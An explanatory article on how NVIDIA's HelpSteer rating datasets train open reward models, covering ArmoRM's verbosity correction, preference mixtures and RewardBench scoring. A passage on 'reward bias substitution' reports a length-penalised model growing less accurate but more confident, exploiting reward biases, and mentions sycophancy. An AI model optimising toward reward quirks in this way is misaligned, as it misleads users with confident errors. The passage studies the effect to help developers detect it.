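# How the HelpSteer datasets are used in open reward models

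## What the HelpSteer datasets contain

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are public collections of chatbot responses that people have rated for quality. NVIDIA released HelpSteer in November 2023 and HelpSteer2 in June 2024. Every entry has a prompt, one response to it, and five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers mostly use the scores to train reward models, which score responses to prompts.

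A reward model stands in for human judgement that nobody can write down as a rule. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers copy a language model and train the copy on human preferences until it can predict which of two texts people would like better. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its responses earn higher scores from the copy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses of reward models, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one.

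### Two ways to train a reward model

In both standard methods, a language model reads the prompt and the response, and a small linear layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one or more scores.

A regression reward model predicts the attribute ratings themselves. For HelpSteer data the linear layer outputs five numbers, and training minimises the squared error between each prediction and the human rating:

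$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(r_k(x,y) - a_k\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r_k$ is the predicted score for attribute $k$, and $a_k$ is the rating. An error of two points adds four times as much to the loss as an error of one point.

A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs a single number and learns from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The name comes from a 1952 statistical model that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Training pushes up the probability of the label people gave:

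$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. If the model scores them equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change it, so training never fixes what a score of 4 means. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a response that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. A regression reward model ties its scores to the rating scale, which makes them comparable across prompts, but only to the extent that the raters used the scale consistently, so that a 3 for a poem means roughly the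 same as a 3 for a tax question.

The methods also need different data. Rating four responses separately takes four judgements, while comparing every pair takes six. With ten responses, it takes ten judgements to rate them and 45 to compare every pair. But ratings are coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) points out that two responses can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even when a reader would clearly prefer one.

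### The five attributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, wrote the definitions, and HelpSteer2 kept them nearly unchanged:

- Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the response. A 4 fits the spirit of the request completely; a 0 misses the essence of what the user wanted.
- Correctness covers errors and omissions together. A response with no false statements still loses points if it leaves out something the prompt asked for.
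- Coherence is clarity and self-consistency. Contradictions and confusing passages lower it, and so does repetition.
- Complexity is the level of the language, from wording a child can follow (0) to the professional prose of a lawyer or scientist (4).
- Verbosity is length relative to what the prompt calls for, from as concise as possible (0) to long-winded or very detailed (4). Two responses of identical length can get different scores.

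The complexity and verbosity scores describe a response without judging it, so a 4 for verbosity is no better or worse than a lower score. These scales suit the purpose for which NVIDIA collected HelpSteer, which was SteerLM, a training method that lets the user set the attribute values the language model should match. To give a user short answers in plain words, the model must have learned what responses with low scores on both scales look like. A developer who wants one overall reward has to decide whether and how to use the two scales.

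An example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows how the scores work. The prompt contains a short paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it includes any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets the full 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A second response gives the same answer in a full sentence. It also gets 4 for correctness and coherence, but 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. Its helpfulness score is 3 because the user had asked for one word.

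A response can also score high on coherence when it is otherwise poor. In an example from the original guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a text on blue light, and the response copies the text's opening sentence. It scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness but 4 for coherence.

Some of the five scores add little information. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, up from 0.85 in HelpSteer, so a regression reward model is trained on nearly the same target twice. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4 because the models that wrote the responses were seldom incoherent. HelpSteer2 raters also recorded a pass or fail for safety, their confidence in the correctness score, and checkboxes for specific faults such as missing information. The standard entries contain only the five attributes, although the checkboxes would have helped developers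 see why a response lost points.

### What changed between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2023 | June 2024 |
| Rated responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Prompts | 10,459 | 10,681 |
| Responses per prompt | four, before filtering | two |
| Source of prompts | about half from the contractor Scale AI, the rest from templates | over 95% from ShareGPT |
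| Average prompt length | 2,492 characters | 713 characters |
| Average response length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Raters per response | one | at least three |
| Pool of raters | about 200, all in the US | about 1,000, all in the US |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

HelpSteer2 has fewer ratings than HelpSteer, but each took far more work to produce. At least three people scored every response, and NVIDIA discarded about half of all the scores it collected before combining the rest into one score per attribute. HelpSteer2 raters also scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, whereas HelpSteer raters judged each response on its own. Scoring the two in succession helps raters make the difference in scores reflect the difference in quality.

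A single 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model produced all the responses in HelpSteer. In HelpSteer2, several generations of NVIDIA models produced about 86% of the responses, the open model Mixtral 8x7B produced 8%, and people wrote the remaining 6%. Its two responses to each prompt always come from different sources. HelpSteer2's responses are on average three times as long as HelpSteer's and closer to the output of current chatbots, although they date from early 2024 and are old as of late 2026.

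HelpSteer2's prompts are more conversational than HelpSteer's, which lean towards office work. Many HelpSteer prompts include a document to summarise, rewrite or extract facts from, which makes them long. Nearly all of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users volunteer their conversations. NVIDIA grouped these prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. About 29% of the samples are conversations of several turns. To avoid breaching OpenAI's terms, the team deleted ChatGPT's replies and had an NVIDIA model write new ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting conversations are not fully coherent. Raters scored only the final response.

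The choice of source limits what HelpSteer2 covers. People who post their chats are not a random sample of users, and the prompts date from before April 2023. A language classifier removed non-English prompts because the raters were not expected to know other languages. The raters also had no expertise in code, so simple filters removed prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages, and raters skipped any coding tasks that remained. General questions about software stayed in. Training a reward model on HelpSteer2 alone therefore provides almost no human ratings of code or non-English text, so any ability to judge them must come from the base model or carry over from other tasks.

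All the raters lived in the United States. This probably matters more for some attributes than others. What counts as a factual error doesn't vary between countries, but what counts as a helpful tone or too many words may well, and neither dataset has ratings from other countries to check this against.

### Why outside groups wanted the data

Much of the datasets' appeal came from their CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and adapt the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. Several popular alternatives were more restricted. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from late 2023, use OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters, and OpenAI's terms at the time forbade customers to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". This restriction was tolerable for academics but created a legal risk for companies building their own chatbots.

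This account of the risk comes from NVIDIA, which had a competing dataset to promote, and the company's wording has softened. In 2023 Wang and colleagues called training on GPT-4 output "potentially litigious". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says only that use of such data "can be limited in some commercial settings".

Permissively licensed data with human labels existed before HelpSteer2. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has an MIT licence, and the volunteer project Open Assistant has an Apache one. But their responses come from weaker models than HelpSteer2's, and their quality control was looser. HelpSteer2 combines recent responses, careful ratings and free commercial use in about ten thousand response pairs, which take little compute to train on.

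Outside groups soon added HelpSteer2 to preference mixtures, which are training sets of preference pairs drawn from several datasets. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference both include it, and by NVIDIA's count the top ten models on the RewardBench leaderboard in November 2024 had all used it. However, a mixture can lose HelpSteer2's licensing advantage, and Wang and colleagues rank both mixtures below the HelpSteer releases for commercial use. The original 2023 HelpSteer dataset is also still used. *ORBIT* (2026) uses it to test a way of making a language model more helpful, coherent and concise without retraining.

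NVIDIA has since moved from ratings to comparisons. HelpSteer2-Preference, from October 2024, uses the same prompts and responses as HelpSteer2. It adds which response raters preferred, how strongly on a scale from −3 to 3, and a written reason, with 7,118 pairs remaining after filtering. HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA described in May 2025, has 40,476 new comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. It adds sections for code and for 13 languages other than English, which were the two largest gaps in coverage. Neither release adds attribute ratings, so developers who want those still have to use HelpSteer or HelpSteer2.

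### How RewardBench scores a reward model

Most published claims about models trained on this data rely on RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Each task has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the task right if the chosen response scores higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The size of the gap and the scale of the scores don't matter, so regression and Bradley-Terry reward models can be compared directly. A model with five outputs must first combine them into one number.

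| Category | Tasks | What the reward model has to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a good response over a clearly worse one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | the better of two similar responses, or a response to the actual prompt over a polished one that misses it |
| Safety | 740 | a refusal of a dangerous or offensive request, or an answer to a harmless one that sounds alarming |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct maths or code over a version with errors |
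| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | the response people preferred in four older test sets |

In Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, accuracy is the share of tasks won. Reasoning has more than twice as many code tasks as maths tasks, so Lambert and colleagues give the maths tasks extra weight to make the two count equally. The Prior Sets score is the plain average of the accuracies on its four test sets, even though they range from 221 to 9,000 tasks. The overall score is a weighted average of the category scores, with Prior Sets given half the weight of each other category.

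NVIDIA leaves the Prior Sets category out of its RewardBench scores. Its researchers argue that the category favours models trained on the matching training data, and that its labels are noisy, since even those models stay below 70% on some of the sets. Both objections are fair, but the omission changes the overall score. The open reward model ArmoRM scores 89.0 overall in the original RewardBench table and 90.8 in the HelpSteer2 paper, although its results in the categories they share are identical. Published overall scores are therefore comparable only if both include Prior Sets or both leave it out.

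RewardBench is also dated. By 2025 the best models scored above 95%, and Wang and colleagues describe flaws that let a model choose the right response for the wrong reason. In the maths tasks, for example, the chosen responses put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it under a heading, so a model could tell them apart by formatting alone. In RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor, the model has to find one correct response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Its six categories are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties, where several answers are equally right. Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, so readers need to know which version a score comes from.

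## Training on the ratings and correcting for length

The simplest way to use the ratings is to train a regression reward model on them. ArmoRM, which the open-source group RLHFlow released in June 2024, does this in its first stage, predicting 19 ratings for each response. In the second stage, a small gating network uses the prompt to set how much each rating counts towards the final score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

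ArmoRM was trained on the original HelpSteer, not HelpSteer2, which came out in the same month as ArmoRM. The training data includes 35,000 HelpSteer examples, which supply five of the 19 scores. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models appear in ArmoRM's results table as competitors.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues preferred ratings to preference pairs because a pair doesn't record how much better one response is than the other. Two responses rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two rated 2 and 3. The researchers also wanted a reward made up of separate scores, so that developers could see when a response gets most of its reward from its length and change the weights.

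### Fitting 19 scores on a frozen model

ArmoRM's first stage combines eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total, 6% of them from HelpSteer. UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback supply five scores each, and four other datasets supply one each. The eighth, a set of maths problems, adds examples to one of UltraFeedback's scores.

HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, while the safety dataset BeaverTails has only true-or-false labels. The team rescaled everything linearly to run from 0 to 1, so a HelpSteer rating of 3 becomes 0.75 and a "safe" label becomes 1. Even after rescaling, a 0.75 from a HelpSteer rater may describe a better or worse response than a 0.75 from GPT-4, which rated UltraFeedback.

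HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness ratings, and HelpSteer's correctness attribute is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. ArmoRM keeps these similar attributes separate because the two datasets used different judges and instructions. For example, it predicts one score for helpfulness according to HelpSteer's raters and another for helpfulness according to GPT-4, UltraFeedback's judge.

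No example has all 19 ratings. A HelpSteer response has five, and the loss skips the other 14:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \in K} \bigl(w_k^{\top} f(x,y) - a_k\bigr)^2$$

Here $K$ is the set of attributes rated for the example, $a_k$ is the rescaled rating, $f(x,y)$ is the language model's internal state after it reads the prompt and response, and $w_k$ are the weights for attribute $k$.

Only the weights $w_k$ change during training. The language model stays frozen. It is a Llama 3 8B that four of ArmoRM's five authors, working with others, had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. The ArmoRM team could therefore run every response through it once, save the results and fit the linear layer on an ordinary CPU. The drawback is that ratings for one of the 19 scores can't improve the others. With $f$ fixed, each score is a separate linear regression on its own ratings, so the verbosity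 weights are fit entirely to HelpSteer, and the other 550,000 examples don't affect them.

### Choosing the weights for each prompt

ArmoRM ranks responses by a weighted average of 19 scores. The weights depend on the prompt because safety, for example, matters a great deal for a request about explosives and hardly at all for a maths problem. The gating network takes the frozen model's internal state at the end of the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1.

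The gating network has three hidden layers and trains on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, including 37,000 pairs derived from HelpSteer. The rest of the model stays frozen. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the scores multiplied by a learned constant that starts at 100. The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so two responses may differ by only 0.02, which would barely change the loss without scaling. The constant initially turns that gap into 2 points.

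This second stage loses some of the benefit of regression. The final scores may not be comparable across prompts, because the weights change from prompt to prompt and were trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

### The verbosity correction

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their scores were highly correlated with verbosity. The gating network can't fix this, because its weights are never negative. If 15 scores all tend to rise with verbosity, any average of them will too, and the network can't subtract the verbosity score to compensate. The team therefore subtracts it beforehand, from each score separately:

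$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The verbosity score $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is learned from HelpSteer. The team sets each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score $r_i'$ is uncorrelated with $r_{\text{verbose}}$ across the responses in UltraFeedback.

With Pearson correlation, the ordinary linear kind, there is a formula for the right value. The covariance of $r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$ with $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is $\rho\sigma_i\sigma_v - \lambda_i\sigma_v^2$, where $\rho$ is the original correlation and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. Setting this to zero gives

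$$\lambda_i = \rho \, \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_v}$$

The value of $\lambda$ differs considerably between the two sets of human ratings that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.2555 and standard deviations of 0.9793 and 0.9287, so $\lambda$ is about 0.27. In HelpSteer2, the correlation is 0.0600 and the standard deviations are 1.2703 and 0.7571, so $\lambda$ is about 0.10.

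Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the same prompt on the original 0–4 scale:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Verbosity | 3 | 1 |
| Corrected with λ = 0.27 | 3.19 | 3.43 |
| Corrected with λ = 0.10 | 3.70 | 3.60 |

The shorter response wins only under the first value. The order flips at a penalty of 0.15 per point of verbosity, where two extra points cancel the longer response's 0.3 lead in helpfulness.

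ArmoRM's actual values will differ from these. The team used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and has no such formula, so the right value must be found by numerical search. They also applied it to predicted scores on UltraFeedback, whereas the example uses human ratings on the HelpSteer sets. The paper doesn't report the resulting values.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the correlation fell so far between the two datasets because HelpSteer2's raters were less influenced by verbosity, but a change in the responses may also explain some of the drop. HelpSteer's responses were much shorter, and among short responses a longer one may be more complete, in which case part of the 0.27 penalises real quality.

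NVIDIA's own way of combining the scores is simpler. To rank responses when training language models, the HelpSteer2 team used

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

for every prompt. The formula has no verbosity term. This avoids rewarding verbosity directly but leaves in place any preference for it within the other three scores. The team chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts, so the formula is partly fitted to the benchmark.

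Training against this score doesn't seem to have made responses longer. The average response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went from 1,514 characters to 1,497 after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The run lasted only 64 steps and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it doesn't show whether longer or less constrained training would lengthen responses. Still, it suggests that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 may need little correction for length.

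### Where the correction can fail

ArmoRM's length correction depends on a verbosity score learned from a narrow set of data. Each HelpSteer response was written by the same model and rated by only one person. The average response in HelpSteer2 is more than two standard deviations longer than the average in HelpSteer, so ArmoRM is often extrapolating when it scores the verbosity of current chatbot output.

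The scale for verbosity and complexity also seems to have shifted between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's SteerLM method worked with both attributes set to 4 when the ratings came from HelpSteer. With HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues got better responses by setting both to 2, which they attributed to the longer and more complex responses in the newer data. A developer who uses ArmoRM's recipe with HelpSteer2 should therefore recompute every $\lambda_i$.

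The zero correlation also holds only for each of the 19 scores separately. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that ArmoRM's final score is not itself decorrelated from verbosity, because the gating network recombines the scores afterwards. For example, corrected helpfulness might rise with verbosity on essay prompts and fall with it on quick factual questions, so that the two trends cancel out. If the gating network gave helpfulness more weight on essays, the final score would favour verbose responses again.

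A correlation between length and score over a whole dataset also mixes two effects. Longer responses to the same prompt may score higher, or prompts that call for long responses may get better responses. Only the first effect changes which response ranks higher, because training and best-of-N sampling compare responses to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues show how much this can matter by testing a different correction, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models, not including ArmoRM, and had each model pick the best of 64 responses per prompt. On general chat prompts, the average correlation between reward and length over the whole dataset fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the five models switched from favouring longer responses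 to favouring shorter ones. On grade-school maths problems, the correction lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, with one model falling from 71.5% to 67.9%.

These effects are modest, and the correction improved the chosen chat responses for two of the five models. The team also used the correction's default strength without tuning it. But ArmoRM's correction has the same weakness, since it is also designed to bring the correlation to zero across a dataset.

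Even a perfect correction would remove some useful information, because a high verbosity score can mean that a response is very detailed or that it is long-winded. When raters find detailed responses more helpful, subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. The gating network can reduce this loss by giving more weight to scores with a small $\lambda_i$ on prompts that need detail, but it is unknown whether it learns to do so.

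### Current reward models may have the opposite bias

ArmoRM's correction assumes that reward models score long responses too highly, which was a fair assumption in 2024 but no longer holds for every model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, again not including ArmoRM, on grade-school maths. Each problem had one wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both versions.

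The oldest of the five, a DeBERTa model from the Open Assistant project, picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. When the answers were equal in length, it did no better than chance. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses.

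For a model like that, subtracting a verbosity score would make the bias worse. Fein and colleagues instead propose correcting the model's internal state. They average the internal states for long correct answers and for short ones separately, take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. This can reduce a bias towards either long or short answers. It lowered the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on chat prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on maths, and average maths accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. However, one of the five models picked worse responses on chat prompts after the correction.

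Developers can also correct the training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate extra response pairs meant to separate content quality from length, and train the reward model on them. This avoids subtracting anything from the scores but, unlike the other corrections, requires retraining the reward model.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

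Correcting a reward model for length can remove the length bias and still leave the language model worse off. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model usually has several correlated biases, so if padding no longer raises the reward, training will push the language model towards whatever else does.

Their main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a Skywork reward model minus a fixed penalty per token. They ran three penalty strengths with four random seeds each:

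| | No penalty | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-ended factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But on open-ended questions the model became less accurate and more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty, not the reinforcement learning itself, caused the change. This is probably because a length penalty discourages hedging ("I'm not sure, but..."), which reward models already tend to give lower scores. The team didn't test this directly.

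I would be wary of carrying these numbers over to ArmoRM.

The experiment covers only one reward model and one small language model, and the drop in factual accuracy varied widely between seeds. The penalty was based on token count, and the team set its strength by hand. ArmoRM instead subtracts a predicted verbosity rating, weighted by a coefficient estimated from data.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench accuracy, is always enough to distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. They construct cases in which the same corrected reward model gets identical benchmark results, but training against it succeeds or fails depending on which language model is trained. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They class ArmoRM's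 correction as undetermined because its developers tested the reward model on RewardBench but never trained a language model against it.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test such a correction by running best-of-N sampling or a short training run with at least two different starting models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as length and accuracy. If quality drops, they suggest retrying with a fraction of the correction. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction is removing something useful.

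### Other models that use the ratings

QRM (Quantile Reward Model) keeps most of ArmoRM's design but predicts a range of ratings instead of a single number. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses the same kind of frozen Llama 3 model, the same datasets, including the original HelpSteer, and ArmoRM's verbosity penalties. For each of the 19 attributes, QRM estimates 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95. The 0.05 quantile is the value that 5% of ratings should fall below. The loss for this quantile weights an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size.

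A gating network then averages the quantiles across attributes. This can erase peaks, although Dorka describes the result as a mixture that can have several. For example, if one attribute is certainly 0.2 and another certainly 0.8, averaging their quantiles gives a single peak at 0.5, whereas a true mixture has a peak at each value.

The extra information is useful for avoiding bad responses. Dorka trained one language model on QRM's average score and another on a version that penalises low quantiles more heavily. The second ended with higher scores at the low end and about the same average. QRM supplied those scores, so the test doesn't show that people would see fewer bad responses. It is also unclear what the spread represents. HelpSteer has one rater per response, so QRM is never trained on two people's differing ratings of the same text. A wide spread may only mean that the frozen model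 can't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Directional Preference Alignment, an earlier method from four of ArmoRM's five authors, also trains its reward model by regression on several attributes. The method aims to give users with different preferences numerical control over a language model's responses, which is closer to NVIDIA's intended use of HelpSteer. That use has been tested less than the reward models have. When Wang and colleagues evaluated an improved SteerLM on HelpSteer2, they set the targets for helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4 and those for the other two attributes to 2 throughout. Their results therefore measure response quality at that setting, but provide little evidence of how closely the model would follow a user who asked for a different one.

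## Turning ratings into pairs, and reading the benchmark scores

A Bradley-Terry reward model needs preference pairs, so developers first have to convert HelpSteer's ratings into pairs. They usually compare two responses on helpfulness alone, label the higher-rated one as chosen and the other as rejected, and discard ties.

In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues used this rule for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Of the roughly 10,150 response pairs in the training split, 7,221 became preference pairs and the rest, about 29%, were ties.

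The rule discards the other four attributes and the size of the gap in helpfulness. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and the other scores 3 for all three. The rule drops the pair because the helpfulness scores tie, even though the first response is more accurate and less wordy.

Losing the correctness ratings matters little, since they nearly duplicate the helpfulness ratings. Losing the verbosity ratings matters more, because a reward model trained only on these pairs has no verbosity score to subtract. Raters also have a real preference between some tied responses. When NVIDIA's raters had to choose between two equally helpful responses, in 45.5% of cases they consistently preferred the same one.

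### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference makes a fair comparison of the two training methods possible, because it adds direct preferences to responses that already had ratings. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on both kinds of label. The scores are for RewardBench without Prior Sets:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
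| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only which response won | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same two steps, with pairs converted from the ratings | 92.9 |

The weighted version of Bradley-Terry multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly raters preferred one response over the other. With this weighting, Bradley-Terry performs about as well as regression.

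The last two rows are the most relevant to converting ratings. Both runs start from the regression model that scored 93.0. Training on real preferences raised the score to 93.7, while training on converted pairs left it at 92.9, presumably because the model had already learned from the ratings behind those pairs. NVIDIA's best model reached 94.1 by moving the weights further in the direction they had changed between the 93.0 and 93.7 models.

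Gaps of a few tenths between these RewardBench scores mean little, because the team tested four checkpoints for each setup on RewardBench and reported the best one. It also used RewardBench to choose the weights for combining the five attributes.

### HelpSteer data in larger mixtures

Outside groups usually combine HelpSteer pairs with other data. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) compares two such mixtures. The older one, RLHFlow's Preference 700K, has about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, including the original HelpSteer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels.

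Skywork's own mixture is much smaller, with 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Who or what chose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | people, through helpfulness ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | people |

In the Magpie sets, Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Skywork then ranked the pairs by the average of their two responses' scores. It kept the top 30% of the maths pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else.

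HelpSteer also enters the mixture indirectly, because ArmoRM was trained partly on the original HelpSteer ratings. Liu and colleagues didn't test how many Magpie labels would change without those ratings.

They noticed that ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than responses from 70-billion-parameter ones. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the 8B set's scores and 0.05 from those of one 70B set. This changed which pairs were selected, but not which response in a pair scored higher, because both came from the same model. Only 42 pairs from the 8B set remained.

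ArmoRM wasn't necessarily wrong. The Llama models wrote their own prompts, and ArmoRM's scores may not be comparable across prompts, so easier prompts for the 8B model could produce the same pattern.

Skywork's smaller mixture gave much better RewardBench scores than Preference 700K. Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.5 with Skywork's data and 86.9 with Preference 700K, and Gemma 2 27B reached 93.8 and 88.1, respectively. The two models already reached 91.8 and 92.6 when trained on Skywork's unfiltered pool of 378,000 pairs, so filtering explains only a little of the difference. The choice of sources seems to have mattered more.

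*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaned version of the 2024 mixture as the seed for a far larger one. Human annotators checked pairs with the help of search engines and language models, and their verdicts guided language models in labelling more data. The next stage brought in Preference 700K. The final training set has 26 million pairs, so the 7,221 from HelpSteer2 make up at most 0.03% of it. The annotators could also overrule the original labels, so some of those pairs may no longer reflect the HelpSteer2 ratings.

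### Working through a RewardBench comparison

In mid-2024, the two leading models with HelpSteer data were NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, trained on HelpSteer2, and ArmoRM:

| | Nemotron-4 340B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 87.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| Overall, without Prior Sets | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Overall, with Prior Sets at half weight | 89.3 | 89.0 |

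Nemotron's first four scores add up to 368.1, and dividing by 4 gives 92.0. To include Prior Sets, add half of 67.4 and divide by 4.5:

$$\frac{368.1 + 0.5 \times 67.4}{4.5} = 89.3$$

Including Prior Sets shrinks Nemotron's lead over ArmoRM from 1.2 points to 0.3. The category scores are more useful than either total. Nemotron scores 10.3 points higher on Chat Hard and ArmoRM scores 3.6 points higher on Reasoning, so the right choice depends on the prompts a developer cares about. The comparison is also weak evidence about the training data, because Nemotron is more than 40 times as large as ArmoRM.

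Even the category scores behind the overall score vary between papers. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists ArmoRM at 90.4 instead of 90.8 because the Safety score in its table is lower.

GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for part of Chat Hard, which further complicates its scores. NVIDIA's best 2024 model trails Skywork's 27B model by 5.7 points there. The gap is at most 2.2 points on the three subsets with human labels, but between 10.8 and 19.2 on the three with GPT-4 labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's model learned GPT-4's preferences from OffsetBias. Alternatively, OffsetBias may teach the skill being tested, since its rejected responses look good but contain errors. Either way, a model trained only on HelpSteer2 may look worse on Chat Hard than it would to human judges.

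### Overlap between training and test prompts

The RewardBench team told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie set might overlap with the benchmark. Its detection script flags any prompt that shares at least seven consecutive words with a test prompt. It found 5,402 such prompts in Skywork's mixture and 15,349 in Preference 700K.

Skywork removed the flagged Magpie pairs and retrained on the remaining 77,000. The 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas both should have dropped if the models had been benefiting from the overlap. Also removing the flagged prompts from the other sources made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preferred response in many of the removed pairs was one that RewardBench counts as worse. That is plausible, because pairs can share a prompt but have different responses or labels. Skywork also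 added early stopping when retraining, which may account for some of the gain.

NVIDIA had a smaller overlap of 42 prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference. Removing them lowered its score from 93.7 to 93.3, a change that checkpoint selection alone could produce.

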